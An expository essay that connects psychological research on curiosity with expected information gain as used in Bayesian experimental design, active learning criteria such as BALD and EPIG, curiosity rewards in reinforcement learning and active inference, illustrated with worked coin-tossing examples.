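# Curiosity as information gain: how active learning and theories of curiosity share a formula

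## What do psychologists and engineers mean by curiosity and active learning?

Curiosity is the desire to find something out. Psychologists have studied it in people and other animals since the late nineteenth century, mostly as a question about motivation. Active learning is learning in which the learner chooses which observation to make or which question to ask next, and the statisticians and computer scientists who study it want to know which choice is best. Both groups use expected information gain, the average amount by which a future observation will reduce the learner's uncertainty about a chosen unknown. Statisticians use it to pick experiments, psychologists to model what people are curious about, and engineers to reward machines for exploring.

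Suppose a five-year-old girl has three toy boxes and time to open one before dinner. The red box holds a wooden duck, which she put there herself. The blue box holds either a toy car or a toy rabbit, and she has no idea which. The green box is a trick toy that shows a cat or a dog at random each time someone lifts the lid, and she has played with it often enough to know this. She will get all three boxes after dinner whatever she does now, and she chooses to open the blue one.

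A psychologist would want to know why she chose the blue box. Opening it early gains her only the knowledge of what is in it, so the psychologist would probably attribute the choice to curiosity, and might ask whether not knowing had bothered her or whether she would have given up a sweet to look. A statistician would ignore her feelings and treat the boxes as three possible experiments, of which she can run only one. She can already predict what the red box will show. She can't predict what the green box will show, but seeing it would tell her nothing about what it will show next time. Opening the blue box answers an open question, so it is the best experiment. Both accounts favor the blue box, but the psychologist is explaining her motive while the statistician is evaluating her choice, and a person can be curious without choosing well, or the reverse.

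Children make choices of roughly this kind. Siegel, Magid and colleagues (2021), in *Children’s exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses*, told four- and five-year-olds that one box held either a shiny pencil or a plain pencil, and that another held either a shiny pencil or a small pillow. The experimenter had put a shiny pencil in both, so the boxes made the same sound when she shook them. She then asked which box the children wanted to open to find the shiny pencil, and 13 of 16 chose the one that might have held the pillow. The rattle ruled out a pillow in that box but could not rule out a plain pencil in the other. These children wanted the pencil itself, though, and not only to know where it was. In later experiments, children shook a box to guess which of two numbers of marbles it held, and they shook it for longer when the two numbers were harder to tell apart by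 ear. Across 16 pairs of numbers, shaking time correlated with the difficulty of the comparison at 0.95, and the actual number of marbles in the box made no difference. But in the first experiment of *What’s in the Box?*, a study of how preschoolers decide when to explore, most four- to five-year-olds chose not to explore when the odds were ambiguous.

### Curiosity in psychology

Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who sorted curiosity along two dimensions in the 1950s and 1960s, as Kidd and Hayden (2015) describe in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*. Perceptual curiosity draws an animal or a person towards novel stimuli and fades as they become familiar. Epistemic curiosity is a desire for knowledge, and Berlyne thought it mainly human. He also distinguished specific curiosity, about one particular thing, from diversive curiosity, a general desire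 for stimulation, as in boredom. Monkeys that work at mechanical puzzles without a food reward show specific curiosity, while rats that explore the unfamiliar part of a maze when they have no task show diversive curiosity. In this scheme, the girl's curiosity about the blue box is epistemic and specific.

In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) find the line between perceptual and epistemic curiosity blurry, since an animal that inspects a new object may remember it for a long time, and a lasting memory is arguably knowledge. The distinction between specific and diversive curiosity is more useful here, because calculating how much an observation will reduce uncertainty requires first saying what the uncertainty is about. Specific curiosity is about a particular unknown, such as what is in the blue box, while a bored rat's wandering has no obvious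 unknown.

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) argued that the theories of the 1960s could not explain why people voluntarily seek out curiosity, which situations bring it on, why it can be intense, or why it passes quickly and tends to disappoint once satisfied. Loewenstein proposed that curiosity is a kind of deprivation that arises when people perceive a gap in what they know or understand. It works somewhat like hunger, in that a small amount of information increases it and a larger amount satisfies it. On this account, people who have never noticed a gap will not be curious about it, however ignorant they are.

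To support this view, Kidd and Hayden cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues (2009), who asked people trivia questions. People were least curious when they had no clue about the answer or were extremely confident of it, and most curious when they had some idea but lacked confidence. The evidence on whether the gap is unpleasant is mixed. Kang and colleagues found that curiosity was accompanied by activity in brain structures that respond to the anticipation of reward. Jepma and colleagues (2012), who used blurred photographs, found activity in regions sensitive to unpleasant conditions, though Kidd and Hayden point out that these regions are also sensitive to many other things. People's own definitions of curiosity vary too. In *Age differences in the conceptualization and experience of curiosity*, both younger and older adults most often defined it as an interest in learning new things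 or challenging what one believes, but younger adults were more likely than older ones to describe an itch to fill a gap in their knowledge.

Many experimenters now define curiosity more plainly, as a desire for non-instrumental information, meaning information that a person cannot use to get a better outcome. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of reading on to learn a fictional character's fate. A forager who samples a new patch to eat better later wants instrumental information, so this definition does not count that as curiosity.

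This definition is useful because an experimenter can build it into a task. Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, trained kea and three-year-olds to push a block into a box that then released a reward. On some later trials, they secretly disabled the mechanism and delivered the reward by hand, so the subject had nothing more to gain by investigating. Each subject then had thirty seconds to peek inside. The children peeked more often when the box had failed than when it had worked. A larger share of the kea than of the children peeked at least once, but the failure did not affect the kea's peeking.

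An experimenter who makes information useless can't ensure that the subject believes it is useless. Kidd and Hayden give the example of a monkey that performs a task for the chance to look around the room. The monkey may expect to see something it can act on. Or natural selection may have favoured animals that seek information in most circumstances, because information is so often useful, and then it is unclear whether the monkey's motive counts as intrinsic. Other writers count seeking useful information as a kind of curiosity. *Boredom and curiosity*, a paper that treats curiosity as an appetite for information, calls the urge to do so "instrumental curiosity".

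So there is no agreed definition, and Kidd and Hayden advise against waiting for one. In their view the competing schemes may reflect differences between scholars' intuitions more than differences in their data, and a good definition should follow a solid description of the behaviour. In the meantime they treat curiosity, in what they call a "rough and ready formulation", as a drive for information. They accept that this has a cost, since different studies will use one term for different phenomena. (Philosophers have a separate dispute about whether a curious person wants information, an answer or knowledge.)

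### The active-learning setting

Active learning is easier to define because the problem has a fixed form. A learner has a set of hypotheses and does not know which is true. It can choose which observations to make, but it can make only a limited number. *Information seeking criteria* (Nakamura, 2021) describes a program that has to learn which web pages a user finds interesting. The program can ask the user to label a page, but each label takes the user some effort, so it should ask as few questions as it can. After each answer, it revises its probabilities for the pages it has not asked about and then chooses the next page. A doctor who wants to reach a diagnosis with the fewest possible tests faces a similar problem.

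One simple rule is to ask about the page whose probability of being interesting is closest to one half. Nakamura illustrates a version of this rule with points scattered around three centres. A classifier trained on the points the rule selected misclassified 11 points, while one trained on randomly picked points misclassified 14. The improvement is modest, and researchers have proposed many other rules, whose performance varies with the data. One of the main ones is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 as a way of comparing experiments.

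A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it gives the hypotheses before an observation, and its posterior is the set it gives them afterwards. Suppose the girl thinks the car and the rabbit are equally likely, so her prior is one half for each. She shakes the blue box and it rattles. Suppose also that a car would rattle eight times in ten and a rabbit twice in ten. She should multiply each prior probability by the chance of a rattle under that hypothesis, which gives 0.4 and 0.1, and then rescale the results to add up to one. Her posterior is 0.8 for the car and 0.2 for the rabbit.

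Entropy is a measure of how uncertain a probability distribution is. If each hypothesis h has probability p(h), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Two equally likely toys give an entropy of 1 bit and eight equally likely toys give 3 bits, while the duck in the red box, of which the girl is certain, gives 0. Her posterior after the rattle has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. The shake therefore removed about 0.28 bits of her uncertainty, and opening the box would remove the rest.

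Entropy does not quite measure Loewenstein's gap. A person with no clue about a trivia question would seem to have the highest entropy, since any number of answers might be right, yet Kang and colleagues found such people among the least curious. Someone with no clue may have no candidate answers in mind, and so no distribution whose entropy anyone could calculate. If so, the formula applies only once a person has hypotheses.

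Uncertainty can be reducible or irreducible. More data would remove reducible uncertainty, such as the girl's uncertainty about which toy is in the blue box. Irreducible uncertainty is due to chance, and no amount of data would remove it. The girl can open the green box a thousand times and still have 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the next animal will be a cat or a dog. (Much of the literature uses "epistemic" for reducible and "aleatoric" for irreducible; this "epistemic" is unrelated to Berlyne's.) Before she opens anything, the blue and green boxes have the same entropy, so a learner that simply chose the box with the highest entropy would have no reason to prefer the blue one.

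Engineers who want a machine to explore often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to take the actions that bring it the most reward, a number it receives after acting. The task usually determines the reward, as with points in a game. In many tasks, though, the reward comes only after a long run of correct actions, and until then the agent has little to guide it. Designers can therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself, for example when it learns something. Modirshanechi and colleagues list novelty, surprise and information gain among the possible intrinsic rewards, along with a measure close to learning progress, the rate at which a learner's predictions or performance improve. They note that researchers often interpret curious behaviour in people and animals as the pursuit of such rewards. In one experiment that Kidd and Hayden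 review, people chose repeatedly among pictures that paid out at different rates. They favoured unfamiliar pictures even though familiarity did not affect the payout, and the researchers could model this preference mathematically as a bonus for novelty.

### Surprise, novelty and information gain

Novelty, surprise and information gain are easy to confuse, and many experiments do not separate them. Novelty is how rarely the learner has encountered a stimulus before. Surprise is how improbable an observation was under the learner's predictions, whether or not the learner learned anything from it. Information gain is how much the observation changed the learner's beliefs.

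Modirshanechi and colleagues use two sequences of letters to distinguish novelty from surprise. One repeats the pattern AAAB. The other is random, with A appearing three-quarters of the time and B one quarter. B is rarer than A in both sequences, so it is more novel. Someone who knows the repeating pattern isn't surprised by a B after three As, but nobody can predict when a B will appear in the random sequence. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the learner assigned to what happened. By that measure, each B in the random sequence carries 2 bits of surprise and each A about 0.4.

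Yet an observer who already knows the odds in the random sequence learns nothing about them from another B, even though the B is surprising. Another observer, watching a sequence from its start, thinks after two As that the repeating pattern and the random one are equally likely. If the third letter is a B, it rules out the repeating pattern and removes one bit of uncertainty about which sequence this is. Similarly, a cat in the green box and a car in the blue box are equally surprising, since each had a probability of one half, but only the car changes what the girl believes about what the box holds.

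Modirshanechi and colleagues note that information gain sometimes counts as a form of surprise. Many authors use "Bayesian surprise" to mean realised information gain, which is how far an observation moved the learner's beliefs. The learner can calculate expected information gain before looking, and so can use it to choose where to look.

The difference affects how we interpret the experiments. Kidd and her colleagues showed seven- and eight-month-old infants sequences of events and found them most likely to look away when an event was either highly predictable or highly surprising, which is hard to explain if surprise alone holds their attention. The case of the children who peeked into the broken box is more ambiguous, because the box's failure was surprising and the children could also expect to learn the cause by looking inside. Either could have prompted the peeking. In *Quantifying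 Curiosity*, Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo used a reinforcement-learning model to try to separate the effects of surprise and expected information gain on people's curiosity.

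## How is the expected information from an observation calculated?

A learner cannot know beforehand how much an observation will teach it, because that depends on what it observes, but it can average over the outcomes it thinks possible. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, devised for communication, to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. (The value of information is a separate quantity that measures how much an observation improves a decision.) Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* explains Lindley's proposal as a choice of payoff. If the goal is simply to learn about something, a natural payoff for an experiment is the negative entropy of the posterior, and the best experiment has the highest expected payoff.

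An example with two coins shows the calculation. A learner wants to know the bias of each coin and can toss one of them once. Coin A lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the learner thinks the two values are equally likely. Coin B is fair, and the learner knows this.

The learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about A's bias. If A lands heads, the learner updates as the girl did after the rattle and reaches a posterior of 0.9 and 0.1, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Tails would swap the two probabilities, which gives the same entropy, so the expected information from the toss is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A toss of B provides no information about B's bias, which the learner already knows. Yet the learner is equally unable to predict the two tosses, because each coin has an even chance of landing heads and so each outcome has an entropy of 1 bit.

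In general, the expected information gain of an observation is

EIG = H(h) − Σ p(y) H(h | y)

where h is the unknown, y is a possible outcome, p(y) is the probability the learner gives that outcome, and H(h | y) is the entropy of the posterior it would have after seeing it. The sum runs over all the outcomes.

The value of a second toss of A depends on how the first one changed the learner's beliefs. Suppose it landed heads, so the learner now gives the two biases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second head would raise the probability of the heads-heavy bias to about 0.988 and leave 0.095 bits of uncertainty. A tail would return the learner to even odds, with 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected uncertainty after the second toss is therefore 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits, so the toss is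 worth 0.469 − 0.258 = 0.211 bits. It would be worth the same if the first toss had been tails. Adding the 0.531 bits from the first toss gives 0.742 bits for the two together. A third toss is worth only 0.030 bits after two heads, but 0.531 bits after a head and a tail.

A tail on the second toss leaves the learner less certain than it was before. Expected information gain is never negative, but a particular outcome can increase entropy, and this makes it possible to score a single outcome in two ways. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, score it by the drop in entropy, which here is 0.374 bits for a head and −0.531 bits for a tail. Realised information gain, or Bayesian surprise, is instead the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

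D = Σ p(h | y) log₂ [p(h | y) / p(h)]

This is 0.096 bits for the head and 0.737 bits for the tail. By this measure the learner learned more from the tail, because it changed their beliefs more, even though it left them less certain. Both scores average 0.211 bits when weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, and Rainforth and colleagues note that the two averages are always equal. A learner can therefore use either score to decide whether to toss the coin, but an experimenter who wants to predict how someone will react to the tail has to choose between them.

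### Calculating from the outcomes

The same number can come from a calculation that never mentions the entropy of the hypotheses. Prior entropy is the average of −log₂ p(h), and expected posterior entropy is the average of −log₂ p(h | y). Subtracting one from the other leaves the average of log₂ [p(h | y) / p(h)]. Since p(h | y) equals p(h, y) / p(y), where p(h, y) is the probability that h is true and y occurs, this is

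EIG = Σ p(h, y) log₂ [p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y))]

with the sum taken over every pair of hypothesis and outcome. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between h and y. It is zero when the two are independent, as they are for a coin whose bias the learner already knows. It also stays the same if h and y trade places, so the outcome carries as much information about the hypothesis as the hypothesis would carry about the outcome. The expected information gain is therefore also

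EIG = H(y) − Σ p(h) H(y | h)

which is the entropy of the predicted outcome minus the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew which hypothesis was true.

For the first toss of A, the predicted outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. A learner who knew the bias would still have 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the toss, since a coin that lands heads nine times in ten sometimes lands tails. The difference is again 0.531 bits. For B, knowing the bias would not help predict the toss, so the expected information is 1 − 1 = 0. For the second toss of A, the outcome has probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 and an entropy of 0.680 bits, so the expected information is 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. In each case, the amount subtracted is the irreducible uncertainty, and the difference is the part of the learner's uncertainty about the toss that comes from not knowing the bias.

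*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) bases its method on this version of the formula because it is much easier to compute. In machine learning, the hypotheses are usually settings of a model's parameters. When a model has a great many parameters, the entropy of a distribution over all of them is usually intractable, and when it has infinitely many, that entropy is poorly defined. But the outcome is often just a label, such as "interesting" or "not interesting", and its entropy is easy to calculate.

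The version in terms of outcomes also takes less computation. To apply Lindley's version to a thousand unlabelled web pages with two possible labels each, a program would have to calculate two thousand hypothetical posteriors, one for each possible label of each page. The version in terms of outcomes needs only the posterior the program already has. The program can draw a hundred parameter settings from that posterior and record the probability that each setting gives to the label "interesting". It then takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions. A page is like coin A if half the settings predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, and like coin B if they all predict 0.5. The score is high when individual settings make confident predictions that conflict, so Houlsby and colleagues named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement,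 or BALD.

BALD chooses one observation at a time. Finding the best set of observations is NP-hard and so impractical for large problems, but Houlsby and colleagues cite earlier results showing that choosing them one by one can come close to the optimum.

### Other criteria for choosing

The rule of asking about the most doubtful web page is a form of uncertainty sampling, in which a learner picks the observation whose outcome it is least able to predict. This rule uses only H(y) from the last formula and ignores the term that should be subtracted, so A and B tie at 1 bit. If the learner tosses A first, the entropy of A's next outcome drops to 0.680 bits while B's stays at 1 bit, so the learner will toss B forever and learn nothing more. Houlsby and colleagues describe similar behaviour in classification, where programs that choose by predictive entropy keep selecting points close to the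 boundary between two classes or in regions where the labels are noisy. Ignoring the subtracted term is harmless only when every observation is equally noisy, because the term is then the same for all of them.

Expected information gain also reduces to uncertainty sampling if the unknown is the outcome itself. Someone who only wants to know how the next toss will land gets 1 bit from either coin. Coin B scores 0 in the example because the learner there wants to know the coins' biases. The learner has to choose the unknown before using the formula, and Rainforth and colleagues point out that it can be almost anything, including the highest point of a function or the output of an algorithm. Houlsby and colleagues show how to divide a model's parameters into those of interest and the rest, and how to score observations by how much they reduce uncertainty about the first group alone.

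In *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996) instead chose the input that would minimize the expected variance of the learner's model. For the coins, this is the variance of the bias under the learner's beliefs. The first toss of A reduces it from 0.16 to 0.058, and for B it is 0 throughout, so this criterion ranks the tosses in the same order as information gain. The two criteria always agree when there is a single unknown with a normal distribution, because the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance.

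The two measures can disagree in other cases, because variance depends on how far apart the hypotheses are. If A's possible biases were 0.6 and 0.4, its prior entropy would still be 1 bit, but its variance would be only 0.01. The expected information gain of a toss would also fall, to 0.029 bits, but this is because the two biases predict nearly the same outcomes. Variance reduction suits a learner for whom larger mistakes are worse. It took a lot of computation with the neural networks of the time, which needed a matrix inversion to estimate the variance for each new example and computationally demanding retraining to learn from it, so Cohn and his colleagues turned to simpler kinds of model.

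A learner may need to know its parameters only to make predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed scoring an observation by how much information its outcome is expected to give about the outcomes the learner will later have to predict. They call this the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. If the learner will have to predict the next toss of A, the first toss of A has an EPIG of 0.320 bits. If it will only have to predict B, every toss has an EPIG of 0, even a toss of A that would give it a good deal of information about A's bias.

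| Criterion | First toss of A | Second toss of A | Toss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predicted outcome (uncertainty sampling) | 1 bit | 0.680 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain about the coin's bias | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits | 0 |
| Expected reduction in the variance of the bias | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Expected information gain about the same coin's next toss | 0.320 bits | 0.091 bits | 0 |

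Only uncertainty sampling gives B a positive score, and the other three criteria rank the coins in the same order. The example is too simple to show how those three differ, because anything the learner finds out about A's bias also helps it predict A.

### Extreme inputs

The criteria can lead to different choices when a learner has a wide range of inputs to choose from. Suppose a learner wants to find the slope of a straight line through the origin and can measure its height at any distance x, with some error. If the learner's initial uncertainty about the slope and the measurement error both have a variance of 1, a measurement at x gives ½ log₂ (1 + x²) bits of information about the slope. That is 0.5 bits at x = 1 and about 3.3 bits at x = 10, and it grows without limit as x increases, so the learner should always measure as far out as it can. This is ordinary advice in statistics. *Model-based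 Design for GPs*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*, notes that the best design for learning regression coefficients puts the inputs at the corners of the region, "for better or worse".

This advice is good if the line is straight. If the line bends somewhere beyond x = 2 and the learner only needs to know its height between 0 and 1, the distant measurement is useless or misleading.

The physicist David MacKay raised this problem in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He derived separate criteria for different things a learner might want to know: the parameters of its model, the model's predictions in a region of interest, or which of two models is correct. He cautioned that the criterion for parameters, which BALD later used, can favour extreme inputs. His criterion for predictions averages the information gain over a fixed set of inputs the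 learner cares about. Bickford Smith and colleagues say this criterion received surprisingly little attention. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) revived it under the name EPIG, and Bickford Smith and colleagues replaced the fixed set with a probability distribution over the inputs the learner expects to meet.

They also proved how much the two quantities can differ. Their learner is estimating a smooth curve and assumes that the curve's heights at two points are closely related if the points are near each other and almost unrelated if they are far apart. It needs to predict the curve between 0 and 1. If it measures the curve at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, then under their assumptions each measurement gives about half a bit of information about the whole curve, for a total of about 5 bits, but almost none about the stretch between 0 and 1. With more measurements spaced further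 apart, the information about the curve grows to infinity while the information about the predictions shrinks to zero.

In their experiments this mattered most when the learner had many irrelevant inputs to choose from. One experiment used a two-dimensional classification problem with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points and a limit of 50 labels, repeated 100 times for each method. BALD tended to choose points at the extremes and did far worse than random selection. Its accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contains more outliers. EPIG performed well with the large pool. On three standard datasets, of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG did clearly better than BALD in some cases and about as well in others. On images of handwritten digits, EPIG's advantage was largest when the pool contained all ten digits but the task was only to tell 1s from 7s.

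Houlsby and colleagues had defended ignoring the later task by saying that a learner may not know what the task will be, or may want a model that serves many purposes. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested a version of this objection on the digits. They withheld the distribution of inputs that the learner would face, and EPIG still performed strongly using the unlabelled pool in its place. That answers the objection for tasks that resemble the pool. A scientist who wants to understand a mechanism, and has no particular predictions in mind, may still have good reason to seek information about the parameters.

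*When, Where, How* (2026) applies the predictive criterion to tabular foundation models, which are large pretrained models that take a table of labelled examples and predict the missing labels without further training. The method adds a candidate example to the table with each of its possible labels in turn and compares the resulting predictions for a target example. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction. The calculation uses only the model's predictions, so nobody has to specify a prior over parameters.

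### The cost of the calculation

With two coins, a learner can list every hypothesis and every outcome, but few real problems are that small. Rainforth and colleagues argue that computation has been perhaps the biggest obstacle to using the method. If there are only a few possible outcomes, as with labels, a program can still go through each one and average over a sample of hypotheses. EPIG still takes more computation than BALD in this case, because the program has to repeat the comparison for each target input it samples.

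When the outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a temperature, the program has to simulate outcomes as well. For each simulated outcome, it has to estimate p(y), itself an average over hypotheses, so it runs one simulation inside another. Taking the logarithm of an approximate average also introduces a bias. For most problems, cutting the typical error of this nested estimate to a tenth takes about a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary average. Rainforth and colleagues describe several remedies. One, by Goda and colleagues (2022), rewrites the expected information gain as an infinite series of ever finer corrections, samples one at random, and weights it so that the estimate is right on average.

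Running a model even once, such as a detailed physical simulation, can take a lot of computation. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) addresses this problem for experimenters choosing from a finite list of designs. Seventy years after Lindley's paper, it still starts from the expected drop in entropy and its equivalence to mutual information.

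### When the model is wrong

Faster computation does not help if the learner's hypotheses are all false. MacKay wrote that his criteria all assume the truth is among the hypotheses, and that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

The coins show two ways this can go wrong. The first occurs if B has heads on both sides. The learner is certain that B is fair, so it gives every other possibility a prior of zero, which no run of heads can change. It will therefore expect no information from tossing B and never discover its mistake. The second occurs if A is fair. The learner will still expect 0.531 bits from the first toss. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-heavy bias by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Once heads are three ahead, which will often happen by chance, the learner will have removed nearly all of its uncertainty, putting the odds at 729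 to 1 in favour of a bias that A does not have.

A learner can partly protect itself by considering more hypotheses, for instance by giving a small prior probability to B being biased. But it can't list every possibility, and Rainforth and colleagues think some dependence on the model is arguably unavoidable, because the calculation concerns data that don't exist yet. They advise using simpler rules of thumb when nobody can build an accurate model.

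Statisticians have long studied how sensitive Bayesian conclusions are to wrong assumptions, but *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, found much less work on how sensitive the choice of experiment is. One approach it describes is to pick the design that does best in the worst case across a family of priors and noise levels. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats a similar idea as a game in which the experimenter chooses a design, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the most damaging model within a fixed distance of the experimenter's own. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead changes how the learner updates its beliefs. It replaces the probability of the data under each hypothesis with a less strict measure of how badly the hypothesis fits, and derives a matching version of expected information gain.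 In its tests, this method did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

The worst-case methods require the experimenter to set a limit in advance on how wrong the model might be. If the limit is too small, it may exclude the true model, and if it is too large, the experimenter ends up guarding against possibilities that nobody takes seriously. The 2024 review listed two open problems: how to set this limit, and how to relate it to what the experimenter knows about the model's faults.

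## Where do active learning and curiosity use the same formula?

In models of curiosity, expected information gain appears as the reward an agent expects from an action. Suppose that after every observation an agent receives a reward equal to its realised information gain, the divergence D of its posterior from its prior. It doesn't know beforehand what it will observe, so the reward it expects from an action is the average of D over the possible outcomes:

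Σ p(y) D = Σ p(y) Σ p(h | y) log₂ [p(h | y) / p(h)]

Multiplying p(y) by p(h | y) gives p(h, y), and p(h | y) is p(h, y) / p(y), so the right-hand side equals

Σ p(h, y) log₂ [p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y))]

This is the mutual information between h and y, which is the action's expected information gain. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) gives this proof for an agent exploring an unknown environment. An agent that maximizes the reward from its next action will choose the same action as an active learner that starts with the same beliefs and is trying to learn the same thing.

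The proof weights each outcome by the probability the agent gives it, and the agent may be wrong. After one head from coin A, the agent expects 0.211 bits from the second toss. If A is fair, heads and tails are equally likely, and the average reward from that toss is 0.416 bits. Over many tosses of a fair coin, the agent's odds will keep returning to even, and it will receive more reward each time they do. Its total reward will grow without limit, although by its own estimate there was only 1 bit to learn.

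### Rewards for single outcomes

Even when the agent's model is right, its reward matches the drop in uncertainty only on average. After A lands heads, the agent expects 0.211 bits from the next toss, as would an agent rewarded for reducing its entropy. If that toss lands tails, the first agent earns 0.737 bits, while the second loses 0.531 bits because its uncertainty has grown.

The total reward for a sequence of tosses can also differ from how much the agent has learned by the end. The reward for the head was 0.531 bits, which brings the total for the two tosses to 1.268 bits, even though the agent is back at the even odds it started with. If both tosses land the same way, the total is less than the distance between the agent's starting and final beliefs.

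| Two tosses of A | Both the same | One of each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.18 | |
| Sum of the two rewards | 0.627 bits | 1.268 bits | 0.742 bits |
| Divergence of final beliefs from the original prior | 0.905 bits | 0 | 0.742 bits |

Sun and colleagues plotted the sum of the rewards and the divergence from the original prior for 1,000 samples from a distribution with three outcomes. The sum only rose, but the divergence rose and fell because some observations moved the agent's beliefs back towards where they started. The gap between the two became large. They conclude that an agent can add information gains together like ordinary rewards only while planning ahead.

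With some other measures of belief change, the changes from separate steps don't sum to the overall change, even on average. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't know the values of four random bits. It can either see all four at once or see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. Seeing all four gives an information gain of 4 bits, compared with 3 for the other option. But if the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, seeing all four at once gives a reward of 1.875, while each of the three single steps gives 1, for a total of 3. An agent with this reward will choose to learn less, because changing its beliefs in several steps increases its total reward.

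### How the two literatures met

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) made an early link between active learning and curiosity in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, and cited work on experimental design, including MacKay's, alongside Schmidhuber's own papers on curiosity. They proposed that an agent in an unpredictable environment should treat its actions as experiments and look for the sequence with the highest expected information gain. To find such sequences, they used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, with the change in the agent's own estimates as the reward.

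In one test the world had ten states. Nine were predictable, but every action in the tenth led to a random state, so nearly everything worth learning was there. The agent slowly learned to take the quickest route to the tenth state. After 1,024 steps the error in its model was 67.7, compared with 3.0 for an agent that acted at random. After 262,144 steps its error was 0.35, and the random agent's was 1.07.

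The agent had no prior, so its reward was not yet the Bayesian one. It estimated each probability as the share of times an outcome had occurred. Storck and colleagues tried three measures of how much these estimates changed: the total absolute change, the change in entropy regardless of sign, and the divergence of the new estimates from the old. This agent would earn some reward from tossing coin B, because its estimate would shift with the early tosses, while a Bayesian who already knew that B was fair would earn nothing.

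Vision researchers arrived at the Bayesian reward separately. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi (2009) proposed realised information gain as a formal definition of surprise. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, they tracked the eyes of eight people watching television clips and video games. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places that were more surprising than average. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure they tried, and the alternatives included motion and contrast. However, they calculated surprise from the beliefs of a computer model of small image patches, not from the viewers' own beliefs. They also measured realised gain. People looked at places where something had just changed, which doesn't show that they look where they expect to learn.

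In 2011, Sun and his colleagues combined these ideas in an agent that has a prior, receives the divergence of posterior from prior as its reward, and plans for the rewards it expects. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, derived a similar measure for an agent learning how its actions move it around a world. They noted that psychologists, including Oaksford and Chater, had already used an expression of the same form to describe how people test hypotheses. Little and Sommer's measure concerns a slightly different unknown, because it is the expected change in the agent's predictions. For the first toss of A, it gives 0.320 bits, the same as EPIG, rather than 0.531.

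Lopes and Montesano's 2014 survey, *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, defines active learning as any situation in which an agent looks for data instead of waiting to receive it. It treats curiosity as one of three branches of active learning, alongside exploration and interaction with people. More recent papers take this link for granted. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reduction in uncertainty from prior to posterior as an intrinsic reward. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) takes Bayesian information gain as the theoretically optimal objective for curiosity, citing Lindley, MacKay and Houlsby, along with Itti and Baldi, and Sun.

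### Active inference

The formula also appears inside a more ambitious theory. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, holds that perception, learning and action all serve to minimise one quantity, called free energy. Roughly, free energy measures how surprising the agent's observations are under its model of the world. The theory represents what an agent wants as a probability distribution over outcomes, with high probabilities for the outcomes it prefers. To choose between plans, the agent compares their expected free energy, which Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, describe as risk plus ambiguity. If c(y) is the probability that the agent's preferences give to outcome y, then

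G = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / c(y)] + Σ p(h) H(y | h)

The first sum is the risk, the divergence of the outcomes the agent predicts from the ones it prefers. The second is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the agent knew h. Expanding the first sum gives −H(y) − Σ p(y) log₂ c(y). Since H(y) − Σ p(h) H(y | h) is the expected information gain,

G = −Σ p(y) log₂ c(y) − EIG

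An agent with no preferences gives every outcome the same c(y), so the first term is constant. The plan with the lowest expected free energy is then the one with the highest expected information gain. Friston and colleagues therefore list Lindley's experimental design, MacKay's active learning and artificial curiosity among the special cases of active inference.

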